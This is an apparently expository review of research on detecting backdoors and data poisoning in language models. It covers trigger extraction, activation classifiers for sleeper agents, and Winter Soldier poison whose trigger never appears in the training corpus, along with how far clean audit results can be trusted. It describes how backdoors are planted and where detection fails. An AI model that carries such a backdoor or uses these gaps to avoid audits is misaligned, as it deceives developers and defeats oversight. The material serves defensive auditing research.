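Many auditors have the model but not its training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), a Microsoft study, presents a method that works because poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned examples. Fairly simple prompting can often get such a model to output an example in full, including the trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes how the Microsoft scanner uses these leaks. The scanner finds strings that recur in the extracted text and ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of six models whose backdoor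 made them write insecure code, a behaviour with more varied output. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

These results are promising, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 models would have about a 5% chance of producing none. The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained not to respond to similar strings.

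Rare pretraining poison is probably harder to extract than heavily repeated examples, especially if every document contains different text. Only the trigger repeats across documents, so it might still be extractable even if the full documents aren't. A developer could test this by running the scanner on models that had a few hundred varied poisoned documents planted in their pretraining data.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to reconstruct because there may be no exact string to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when the auditor already knows the bad behaviour. One example of a trigger is a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success on a backdoored model based on Llama 2. The method's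 top-ranked group of prompts was closely related to the trigger, but none of the prompts in it set off the backdoor.

It may be easier to tell that something is wrong with a model than to identify the problem. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests four methods that auditors could use to draw out backdoors when they have a model's weights but not its training data. Some of the poisoned models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or had become easier to manipulate in general. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a very similar benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. Not every backdoor has such side effects; the poisoned agents, for example, had normal capability scores.

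### Looking inside the model

Auditors can also examine a model's internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use these activations to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Given a random triggered case and a random normal one, the classifiers scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time, and some versions did so without any knowledge of the trigger. The classifiers could raise an alarm while a model is in use, but in an audit they can detect a backdoor only if one of the test prompts activates it.

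Harmless backdoors planted in the Gaperon models show why it is difficult to search for suspicious components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that the attention heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally represent the output language. Of the heads most important to either function, between 18% and 43% were among the most important to both. Because the backdoor partly reuses ordinary components, an auditor can't expect to find a separate one used only for the backdoor.

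*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language-switching triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders to break a model's activity down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but these didn't always cause the language switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress it. The researchers already had prompts containing the trigger, which an auditor looking for undisclosed poison would lack.

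Harmless backdoors could be most useful here as a test of the auditors. Suppose a developer plants 20 of them without telling the team that searches the model. If the team finds eight, its detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. The search would miss an undisclosed backdoor of the same kind roughly 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also propose planted backdoors as a benchmark for detection methods. Without such a benchmark, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

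### Poison whose trigger never appears in the data

Searching the training data for a known trigger can miss planted content because the trigger may not be there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to link a secret prompt to a secret response when neither appeared in the corpus. They planted other texts, chosen to change a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would.

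The researchers intended this as a way for the owner of a data set to detect that someone had trained on it without permission. The owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that never trained on the data set would pass this check for one random token with a probability of about 20/49,136, or 0.04%. The chance of passing for four secrets with one-token responses is

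(20 / 49,136)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

In a 360-million-parameter model, planted text making up 0.003% of the corpus gave results that had about this probability of occurring by chance. The method also had an effect at 0.001%. Models trained on the planted text scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

The attack requires the person planting the text to know the model's tokenizer and architecture, which an outsider usually wouldn't know for a closed model. The largest model tested had only 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. A response counted as learned if its tokens were among the 20 most probable, so the model might rarely produce it in ordinary use. Planting the secret pair directly, as a normal canary, was still the most effective method.

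Even so, the experiment shows that a developer could search the whole corpus for a suspicious trigger, find nothing, and still have a model that responds to one. Trigger recovery based on memorization could also miss the trigger, because the model might reproduce the planted texts without revealing the secret prompt.

### What a clean result would justify

A clean result is evidence about the kinds of poison the audit could have detected. A claim based on canaries should state the association, the dose, the training stage and the measure. Suppose a developer plants 50 harmless backdoors, each with 256 documents, and none reaches a 10% success rate after preference training. If the 50 are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such backdoors would reach that rate in this run. That would be good evidence about similar backdoors at the same dose, but weak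 evidence about backdoors with 25,000 documents, a different behaviour or a model trained in another way.

How much an auditor can conclude from a search for undisclosed poison that finds nothing depends on how often the search detects backdoors that are present. Suppose an auditor initially thinks that one model in 100 is poisoned. If a scanner with no false alarms detects 88% of backdoors, about the rate in the Microsoft tests, finding nothing would lower that estimate to about one in 810. If it detected only 10% of the backdoors an attacker would use, the estimate would fall only to one in 111. The detection rate for rare pretraining poison is unknown, but developers could measure it by planting their own backdoors.

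A model still needs controls on what it can do after a search finds no planted content. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting agents' permissions, running commands in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures can stop a planted command even if every search for its trigger has failed.
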